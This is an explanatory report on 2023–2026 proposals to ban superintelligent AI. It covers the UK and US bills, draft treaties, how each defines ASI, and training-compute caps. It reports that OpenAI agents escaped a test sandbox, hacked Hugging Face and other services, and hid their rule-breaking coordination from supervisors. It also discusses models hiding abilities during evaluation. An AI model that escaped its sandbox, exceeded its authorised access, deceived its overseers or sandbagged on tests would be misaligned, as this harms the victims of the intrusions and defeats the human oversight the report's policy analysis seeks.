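# Proposals to ban advanced AI worldwide, and whether large AI operators can be restricted

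## What has been proposed, and the concepts needed to follow it

Proposals to ban advanced AI are open letters, draft laws and draft treaties that would stop companies and governments from developing the most capable artificial intelligence systems, either permanently or until developers can show that the work is safe. Most recent proposals target artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers and campaigners began publishing such proposals in 2023. In September 2026 legislators introduced bills to ban ASI in the UK Parliament and the US Congress. Neither bill has become law, and no international agreement of this kind exists.

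Supporters of a ban fear that humans could lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and many think this could cause human extinction. Critics doubt that anyone could enforce a ban, and they warn that a country that stops will fall behind one that continues. Both sides agree that a handful of companies build the most capable models in very large data centres. A government can find those companies and give them orders. It is harder to tell whether restricting them would also restrict the technology, and the answer depends on how companies make and run AI.

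### How companies build and run advanced AI

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To set these numbers, engineers train the model on text split into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the engineers train the model further on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. This later stage turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can use software tools to work through long tasks.

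The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model. A rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

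No ordinary computer can do this. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1. Meta used about 16,000 of them, which cuts the time to around ten weeks. At roughly $30,000 each, that many chips would cost about half a billion dollars, not counting buildings, networking or electricity. The chips must constantly exchange results during training, so companies put them on one site and connect them with very fast links. A cluster of that size draws roughly 20 megawatts, and the leading developers have since built much larger ones.

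Running a copy of the finished model for users, which engineers call inference, needs a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. Each token takes only two operations per parameter, and one server with eight H100s can hold a compressed version of Llama 3.1. Inference still fills data centres, because a company with hundreds of millions of users runs a great many copies. The small amount of hardware needed for a single copy explains why so many proposals concentrate on training. A limit on training stops a model from being made, whereas a model that someone has already copied is very hard to withdraw. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta published its weights for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access.

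Two trends make training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained from a given amount of training compute, rises as methods and data improve, so reaching a given level of ability takes less hardware. Newer models can also use extra computation at inference, by working through a problem at length before they answer, so their abilities no longer depend on training compute alone.

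The expense still keeps the field small. The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several companies in China. Google and Meta own large data centres, while Anthropic and OpenAI have rented much of their capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Either arrangement creates a large centralised AI network, in which one company trains a model and runs it, often in many copies, in large data centres that it owns or rents.

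### Bans, moratoria and pacing

The debate includes three kinds of restriction, and people often use their names loosely. A ban is a prohibition that lasts until a legislature or the parties to a treaty repeal it. A moratorium halts development until developers meet some condition, so its force depends on the condition and on who decides whether they have met it. Pacing lets development continue at a slower rate.

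Senator Bernie Sanders, the sponsor of the American bill, wants a ban, while companies that share some of his fears favor pacing. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts his permanent prohibition of superintelligence with OpenAI's idea of gradually raising the permitted level of intelligence as safety techniques improve. Under OpenAI's approach, a company still reaches its goal, only later, which matters greatly to firms whose valuations depend on expected breakthroughs.

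### From the pause letter to a draft agreement

The first proposal to reach a wide public was a moratorium. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not agree to one. No leading developer stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, within months. Later campaigns learned from the letter that a voluntary halt requires each company to trust its rivals.

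Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil tried to address that problem later in 2023 with a draft treaty. Its main provision was a global compute cap, which would prohibit training any system with more than an agreed amount of compute. It also called for negotiations on an international agency to enforce the cap. No government took up the draft. Miotti leads ControlAI, the campaign group that later wrote the UK bill.

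In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably. Because the prohibition would end once both conditions were met, it is a moratorium. The target had changed since 2023, from the next generation of models to a kind of system that nobody had yet built. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, signed the statement, as did Bengio. It remains open for signature and has no legal force.

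A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, published the most detailed design so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training, forbid research that advances towards ASI, and track AI chips so that each side could check on the other. Existing AI applications would remain available. This too is a moratorium, as the word "premature" implies. MIRI's researchers conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. No state has adopted the draft.

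### The summer of 2026

Employees of AI companies also called for restraint in a July 2026 open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. As the title indicates, the letter belongs with the proposals for pacing, and it does not bind any company.

Both sets of legislators would cite an incident from the same month. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when the models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also entered four other publicly available services. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) adds that the models used publicly exposed login credentials.

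Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, which had left the test environments connected to the internet, so this was not an escape like the one in the OpenAI case. MeriTalk reports that Meta acknowledged a similar misconfiguration, after which one of its models hacked another company. In September, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, described the common pattern to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). Narayan said operators gave an agent a task, usually with rules or details about its environment, and left it to work for hours or days, deciding for itself how to do the task, with little or no further instruction.

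None of these systems was a superintelligence, and a sceptic can take the incidents as a reason to build better test environments, but the bills' sponsors see them as a warning about what comes next. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the UK bill, wrote in PoliticsHome that without action the hack would be only the first of many. He had already proposed a "kill-switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill to deal with dangerous AI, but he thought this power would be of limited use against systems smarter than the engineers and security officials in charge of them. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also links the bills in both countries to growing fears of systems that escape human control.

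On 7 September Andrew Gee, an independent member of the Australian House of Representatives, introduced a narrower bill. It would require shutdown mechanisms in certain advanced systems and halt the construction of new AI data centres until Parliament puts safeguards in place. According to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026), existing facilities could keep operating, and the House had not scheduled further debate. Because the moratorium applies only to construction, it would leave developers free to train stronger models in their existing data centres.

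### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating ASI in the United Kingdom, so it is a ban in the strict sense. It defines ASI by the danger a system poses to national security and to the authority of the state, which greatly affects which systems it would cover. The authorities would also monitor and restrict precursors, meaning the capabilities, resources and activities that could contribute to building ASI.

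ControlAI wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill lists prevention "within the United Kingdom" first among its purposes. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents domestic prohibition as a first step towards an international agreement, which the group wants the UK to lead in negotiating. That order reflects what a British statute can do. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so a British ban would matter mainly as an example and as an opening position in negotiations.

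The bill has more support than most of its kind. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask him to support it and to use the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories include 15 former ministers, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and politicians from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*).

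The procedure still hurts the bill's chances. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but gives the bill no government time. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills, which come from individual legislators rather than ministers, very rarely become law because parliamentary time is so short.

The bill's second reading, when MPs debate its general principles, was due on Friday 13 November, but it appears that no debate took place. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, was describing a debate on 19 November, and Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, also called it the first. That would be false if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* confirms that Lake's debate went ahead.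 This evidence is indirect and does not show what happened to the bill on the 13th.

Such a bill can easily go undebated on its scheduled day. On the Fridays that the Commons sets aside for private members, the first few bills usually take up the day. The clerk then reads out the titles of the rest, and a single call of "Object" postpones a bill to a later date. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows how routine this is. Members objected to one bill after another, including measures on multi-storey car parks and animal shelters, and each received a new date without discussion. A bill without ministerial support has little protection against such objections.

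Sobel's bill has no such support. According to Stan, the government's stated reason is that the bill is not the right approach. On the day Sobel introduced it, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers had not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks. Lord Wood of Anfield set out the wider policy on 28 September, when he replied for the Foreign Office to a written question about international rules on superintelligence. He said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He was not discussing Sobel's bill, but his answer shows where the government and Sobel disagree. Regulation at the point of use begins when somebody puts a system to work, whereas Sobel wants to act before the system exists because he doubts that anyone could control it afterwards.

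Burnham's own language became much more urgent in the autumn. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He relied on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work, had "come a lot closer in recent months". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, also quotes the institute's broader judgement that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute called itself "highly uncertain" on the point.

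His answer was a proposed G20 agreement, the "Manchester Compact", and a new Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact: people should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four bans any type of AI system. The government now describes the danger much as Sobel does, but it has not accepted his remedy.

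### The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced his legislation on 3 September 2026. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI released its model Astra the same day. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches human ability across most kinds of mental work. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill on 23 September, though some reports give the date of the announcement instead.

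*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar summarize it, would permanently bar any person or company from developing or deploying ASI, on pain of prison or the forced dissolution of the company. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level federal department is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. This pause has no set end date, and Congress would first have to create and fund the department. A slow or hostile administration could prolong the pause by leaving the department unfinished.

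Sanders and Casar's bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent ASI worldwide. Sanders compares this with the nuclear arms treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. President Trump, by contrast, told the UN General Assembly the day before the bill's introduction that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

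Several people who work at the companies concerned have endorsed the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. Their support shows that some insiders share the fear behind the bill, though a few endorsements are weak evidence of opinion across companies with thousands of staff. According to the same report, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, where members had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

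In November the Senate version, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Both will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. The speech followed an announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company was halting development of its most advanced models for fear that humans could lose control of them, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Such a halt binds only the company that declares it, and that company can end it at any time.

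The new Congress will be more favorable to the bill because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. The majority party chooses the committee chairs, who can give a bill a hearing it would otherwise never get. Even with a hearing, the bill would still face obstacles to becoming law. It comes from the party's progressive wing, most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, who can veto whatever passes, remains president until January 2029.

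## How the proposals define the AI they would ban

A law against artificial superintelligence has to describe something that nobody has built, and the name alone does little to define it. In September 2026 President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In official US usage, nearly the same term now covers every AI system.

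The penalties make precise wording more important. An engineer could face 20 years in prison under the US bill and life under the UK one, so the law has to specify in advance which work is a crime. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits. Inspectors also need a workable definition, because they may have to decide whether to stop a project while the model is still in training. A laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but there is no equivalent test for intelligence, and developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

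Legislators have defined the AI they would ban by comparing it with human beings, naming a harm it could cause, or listing precursors of superintelligence. The US bill uses all three approaches, while the UK bill leaves out the comparison with humans.

### Comparison with human ability

The American proposal's wording for comparing AI with humans changed within three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people over a wide range of mental work, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Their 23 September press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

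The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" narrows the ban considerably. Several companies openly intend to build artificial general intelligence, which only has to match people. The earlier wording would outlaw such a system, but the later wording would permit it until it surpassed people.

The release also leaves out the clause on easy modification, which covers the common case where a company publishes or sells a model and customers improve it with software tools or a little extra training. Without that clause, a developer could stop just below the legal limit and let its customers take the model past it.

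Neither version specifies which humans the AI would be compared with. A model might outperform the average adult in a subject long before it outperforms the best specialist, and later still it might outperform a large team of specialists. Models also have very uneven abilities, so a court would need a list of domains and a way to decide when a system had surpassed people in "most" of them. Test scores would help, but developers can train for a well-known test, and a test stops being informative once every strong model passes it.

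The definition of superintelligence in an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also requires the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. This would exclude a system that answers hard questions very well but cannot pursue a goal by itself.

Comparing AI with humans is also a poor way to identify dangerous systems. A system that could design a lethal virus but do nothing else would fall outside the definition, because it would be superhuman in only one field.

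### Ability to cause a stated harm

The second part of the American definition covers that gap. It applies to any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. An "or" joins the two parts, so a system that meets either one is illegal. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times describes the test as the ability to "plan and execute" such an outcome. The summary of 3 September also mentioned "undermining" the US government, which might have covered a system that was only very good at political propaganda, but the later release omits that word.

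The UK bill defines superintelligence entirely by the harm it could do. In ControlAI's draft, an ASI system is one that could seriously harm British national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft predates the bill's introduction, so some details may have changed, but Mondaq (2026) quotes an almost identical definition from the version Sobel introduced.

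A British prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the system could overcome or evade one of those four bodies, that serious damage to national security could follow, and that the overcoming or evasion would cause the damage. The definition does not depend on how the system compares with a human being. It also does not require the system to act on its own initiative, so it could include a system that a hostile government directs. Sobel's earlier "kill-switch" amendment set a stricter test. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment covered systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The "and" suggests that a system would have to be capable of all three.

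A harm-based definition prohibits what legislators fear, but it is much harder to apply. Inspectors cannot let a model try to overthrow a government, so experts would have to infer whether it could from smaller experiments, such as attacks on simulated computer networks. The result would also depend on the strength of the defenders. If the police replaced a badly protected computer system, a model that had been able to disable it might no longer legally be a superintelligence, even though nobody had changed the model. Access matters too, since a model with internet access and money can do far more damage than the same model on an isolated machine. The UK draft covers what a system "can" do but does not specify what defences or access a court should assume.

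### Lists of precursors

Precursors are meant to give the authorities something they can find earlier. The US bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Del Schlangen's article in Reason (November 2026). The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is hacking. The sponsors have described further targets in summaries and statements. Common Dreams reported that Casar told reporters the bill prohibits the use of AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, and MeriTalk lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the capabilities the bill would prohibit.

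The UK draft sorts precursors into three groups. Resources are measurable inputs, and compute is the only one ministers must specify. Skills are capabilities that suggest an AI system is getting closer to superintelligence. Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. Ministers could add to each group by regulation.

| Precursor | US bill, as its sponsors and Reason describe it | UK draft |
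|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development | Accelerant: enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy" |
| Hacking | Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | Skill: independently gaining unauthorised access to systems or networks |
| Weapons | Designing nuclear and biological weapons | Skill: independently designing, making, modifying or procuring dangerous technology, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and armed robots |
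| Evading shutdown | Subverting shutdown commands | No separate entry |
| Manipulation | Absent from the sponsors' summary | Skill: independently persuading or deceiving people into seriously harmful acts |
| Acquiring money | Absent from the sponsors' summary | Skill: independently obtaining enough funds or credit to buy infrastructure, services or staff |
| Compute | Sets the scope of the pause | Resource: suppliers must keep records |

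The two bills attach very different consequences to these lists. Reason reports that the US bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the six traits, including deploying it inside the company that made it. Sanders and Casar's summary describes a milder procedure, in which the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The two accounts are compatible if the owner of a banned model must hand it over for this process. But the owner would still possess an illegal system until the process succeeded, and neither the summary nor the September release mentions a grace period.

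Removing a capability from a model may also be difficult. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and a determined user may be able to extract it. Much of the same knowledge makes the model good at programming.

The ControlAI draft would allow people to own a model with one of the four skills but would restrict making that skill stronger. Developers would have to follow government precautions against material improvements, such as filtering their training data, and anyone who set out to produce such an improvement would commit the offence of facilitating superintelligence. If the improvement was unintended, the court would presume that there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, but the prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or carried on when a reasonable person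 with the same expertise would have stopped.

Anyone who intentionally pursues automated AI research, an accelerant, commits an offence with the same maximum penalties as building a superintelligence, even if the project never produces a dangerous model.

That offence has a large exception. An AI system has "material autonomy" only if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could let AI systems propose and run nearly all of its experiments if an employee approved each stage in advance. For the four skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count under the draft. The draft has no such rule for accelerants, so a company could argue that a quick signature counts as approval.

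### The definitions applied to current models

OpenAI's models make a good test case because the company has disclosed what some of them did in the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that more than a thousand agents took part to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

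This episode would not satisfy the comparison with human ability, because it shows great skill in one field but not how the models perform in most others. OpenAI's newer model Astra is a closer case, since the company's president said it could qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he is right and Astra only matches people, the 3 September wording would ban it but the 23 September wording would not. He has commercial reasons to praise a new product, so a court would want independent results from many kinds of work before accepting his description.

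The harm-based definitions also probably exclude these models, because breaking into a handful of online services is far less serious than disempowering humanity or overthrowing the federal government. The British test is slightly more open to argument because it includes the word "circumvent". A prosecutor could say that agents which hide their coordination might also evade a police investigation, but would still need evidence that the agents could seriously damage British security. The Hugging Face break-in does not provide that evidence.

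The precursor lists lead to the opposite conclusion. The models gained unauthorised access to other people's computers, a trait listed in the US bill. They also appear to have the equivalent skill under the UK draft. Humans set the original assignment but did not direct the escape or the attack, so the models used the skill independently. The incident does not establish whether the models would also resist a shutdown, which is different from escaping a test environment.

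It would then be illegal for OpenAI to possess the models in their current form in the United States. In Britain, the company could keep them unless the Home Secretary judged that their hacking ability posed a material risk to national security and issued an emergency direction to restrict their use. Any British project designed to make them better at hacking would be a crime.

The clearest published evidence on automated research concerns Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason. The US bill covers what a model can do, so the argument would be about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Under the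 UK draft, which covers how a company organises its work, the same speed would be legal if Anthropic's staff had approved the goals and methods at each stage.

### Whether the US bill covers AI already in use

In Reason, Schlangen mainly objects that the US bill would ban systems for what they could do, and so would outlaw models that companies already run. He relies on a September press release in which the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, said that AI models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both are among the abilities for which the bill would ban a system.

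Schlangen is right about hacking. As he describes it, the trait has no minimum level, and the July incident is a clear example. His argument about research is less certain. He argues that "greatly" modifies only "accelerate", so any model that automates research is illegal, however small its contribution. But the trait is the capacity to automate "the process" of AI research and development, which a court might read as the whole process. A model that writes code and runs experiments under human direction would then be legal. The sponsors' press release supports Schlangen's reading, but judges usually give such statements much less weight than the text of the law.

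Schlangen also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, although Casar told reporters that the bill targets exactly that process and wrote "Ban RSI" on X in November. The missing definition may matter little legally, since the prohibition depends on the trait of automating or accelerating research. That trait is much broader than recursive self-improvement and would cover a tool that makes human researchers far more productive but never builds a successor. In a November podcast interview, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans, but such a bill would have to define the term.

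The phrase "could lead to" is also uncertain in scope. Developers at least know what to look for if the six traits are the complete list, but if they are only examples, a prosecutor could add others, and many ordinary improvements in reasoning or memory could arguably lead to superintelligence.

The bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, and Schlangen objects to this. Capabilities can appear unplanned during training, so an engineer could face prison over a trait that nobody wanted. But if the offence covered only intentional violations, a company that had ignored clear signs of something more dangerous could still truthfully say that it had only wanted an AI that was better at programming. The UK draft also punishes recklessness, but it would have ministers create a scheme to encourage developers who took prescribed precautions to report accidental results without fear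 of prosecution.

The sponsors do not deny that the bill would affect existing AI. Casar said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of humans, according to the Orlando Advocate. Sanders told reporters that, as a father and grandfather, he would rather be called alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". They regard the incidents of 2026 as evidence that the dangerous stage has already begun, so exempting the models involved would make little sense to them.

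This answers the charge of careless drafting, but banning every model with hacking skills would still create a serious problem for security teams, who use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. They would lose a useful tool, while criminals who ignored the law could keep theirs. Schlangen's objection also shows that the bill covers more than its title suggests. Someone who supports a ban on superintelligence may not expect it to remove AI products that people already use.

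The UK draft reduces this problem by penalising improvements instead of possession. Existing models remain legal, and developers can keep working on abilities unrelated to the four skills, though these may be hard to separate from the skills themselves. The draft also requires precautions for capabilities that are likely to improve a listed skill, which would probably include general programming ability.

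### Whether a narrow definition would trigger too late

Removing the precursors would answer Schlangen's objection, but if the ban covered only finished superintelligence, the authorities might be unable to prove a violation until the system could already defeat them. Under the UK definition, for example, the police would have to seize a system defined as one that may be able to make them ineffective. The American summary has a federal agency supervise the destruction of superintelligence, which assumes that the agency would still be able to do so.

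A narrow definition would also let companies train models up to the limit without knowing exactly where it is. The first illegal model might come only months after the last legal one, particularly if AI systems were doing much of the research.

Both bills try to avoid this by prohibiting development as well as deployment. That helps only if investigators can recognise an attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeds, and such an attempt may look very much like a project to build a better commercial assistant. Intent would be easy to prove against a company that had announced superintelligence as its goal, but other companies could stop using the word.

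The emergency direction in ControlAI's draft is a more practical answer. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity when a precursor skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security. The developer need not have broken any rule. Each direction could last up to six months, and renewing it would require a new review and a statement to Parliament. This would let the government act before anyone has proved that a superintelligence exists, although a minister would need good evidence about the model and the willingness to act on it.

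Gradual improvements could still escape the ban. Under the UK draft, an improvement in a skill is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase. A developer might release ten models, each only slightly better at hacking than the one before, and argue that no single improvement was meaningful. The draft does not specify whether an expert should compare a model with its immediate predecessor or with a fixed starting point. Regulations could set a fixed starting point, which would cover the accumulated gain while leaving today's models legal. This would ease the conflict between the two objections, but only if testers could measure the skills reliably.

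### Models that behave differently when tested

Testers cannot read a model's abilities from its weights, so they have to give it tasks and observe the results. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers gave it bad instructions or too few tools, or that it recognised the test and behaved differently. Breaking into a protected network shows that a model has the ability to do so, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

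The UK's AI Security Institute has studied a related behaviour it calls cheating, in which a model goes beyond its assigned task or breaks rules it was told to follow. According to Mondaq, the institute's research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models become more capable. The OpenAI agents tried to conceal their coordination, and although investigators eventually discovered what they had done, a regulator who relies on tests to enforce a ban would need that information before deployment.

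Small differences in legal wording can affect whether a definition covers abilities that a model hides during testing. The American summary refers to capabilities that a system "exhibits" or can easily be modified to exhibit. If a model conceals an ability throughout testing, its owner could argue that the model has not exhibited it, and the clause on modification would apply only if someone could bring the ability out with little effort. The UK draft refers to what a system is capable of doing, so a hidden ability still counts, but the prosecution would still have to prove by other means that it exists.

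Several proposals include measures to make the tests harder to anticipate. Under ControlAI's draft, inspectors could test a model without letting the company watch or record, and the company could not keep or disclose the test's design. The 2025 Senate bill proposes classified and blind evaluations, according to Legisletter. Secrecy would stop developers from training a model to pass a particular test, but it would do less about a model that notices its surroundings are artificial, because the model could do so without having seen the test before.

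Sanders and Casar want their new agency to monitor models throughout their existence, which would give it evidence from ordinary use as well as from formal tests. Their bill's temporary pause on advanced AI applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. This one limit does not depend on a model's behaviour, so an inspector can check it without running the model.

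## Limiting training by computing power or measured capability

A developer must choose a model's size and the amount of training text before training starts, so it can calculate in advance how many operations training will take. An outsider can compare that figure with the hardware, because a given number of chips can perform only so many operations in a month. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, that they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do. They settled for compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

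A numerical limit is also less open to dispute than a phrase such as "most domains". The MIRI draft cites the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison is imperfect because a bomb's yield directly measures its destructive power, while training compute is only loosely related to the harm a model could do. Scher and colleagues suggest a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model.

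### How much training a cap allows

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND converts a cap into a quantity of text. Solved for the number of tokens, it becomes

D ≈ C / (6 × N)

For a model with 70 billion parameters, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows

10²⁴ / (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹² tokens

or about 2.4 trillion. A cap of 10²⁵ allows about 24 trillion.

Meta has trained 70-billion-parameter models both below and above the lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2023 it trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit. A year later it trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second model was much more capable, although it had the same number of parameters.

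Under a cap on compute, a developer can still choose between a larger model and more training text. With 10²⁴ FLOP, it could train a model of 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or one of 400 billion parameters on only 0.4 trillion. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best result for a fixed amount of compute. By that rule, the best model has roughly 90 billion parameters at 10²⁴ FLOP and roughly 290 billion at 10²⁵. Raising the cap tenfold therefore allows a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text.

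Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N has to count only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who used all 671 billion in the formula would get a figure 18 times too high.

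The law also has to define an operation. Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they perform more operations a second when the numbers are shorter. The draft treaty published in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Engineers now do most training with shorter numbers, so a developer could argue that much of its work does not count. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the actual number in the developer's format, whichever is higher.

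### The thresholds compared

Under the MIRI draft, governments would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. A cap of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them have published weights. Scher and colleagues accept that no government can stop people from using those models, but they think governments can prevent large modifications.

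Miotti's proposed treaty also starts prohibition at 10²⁴, and it starts regulation at 10²¹. It is stricter in that states would have to ban the possession and use of systems above the limit as well as their development. In 2023 that would have removed GPT-4 from the market. The treaty would separately ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they use.

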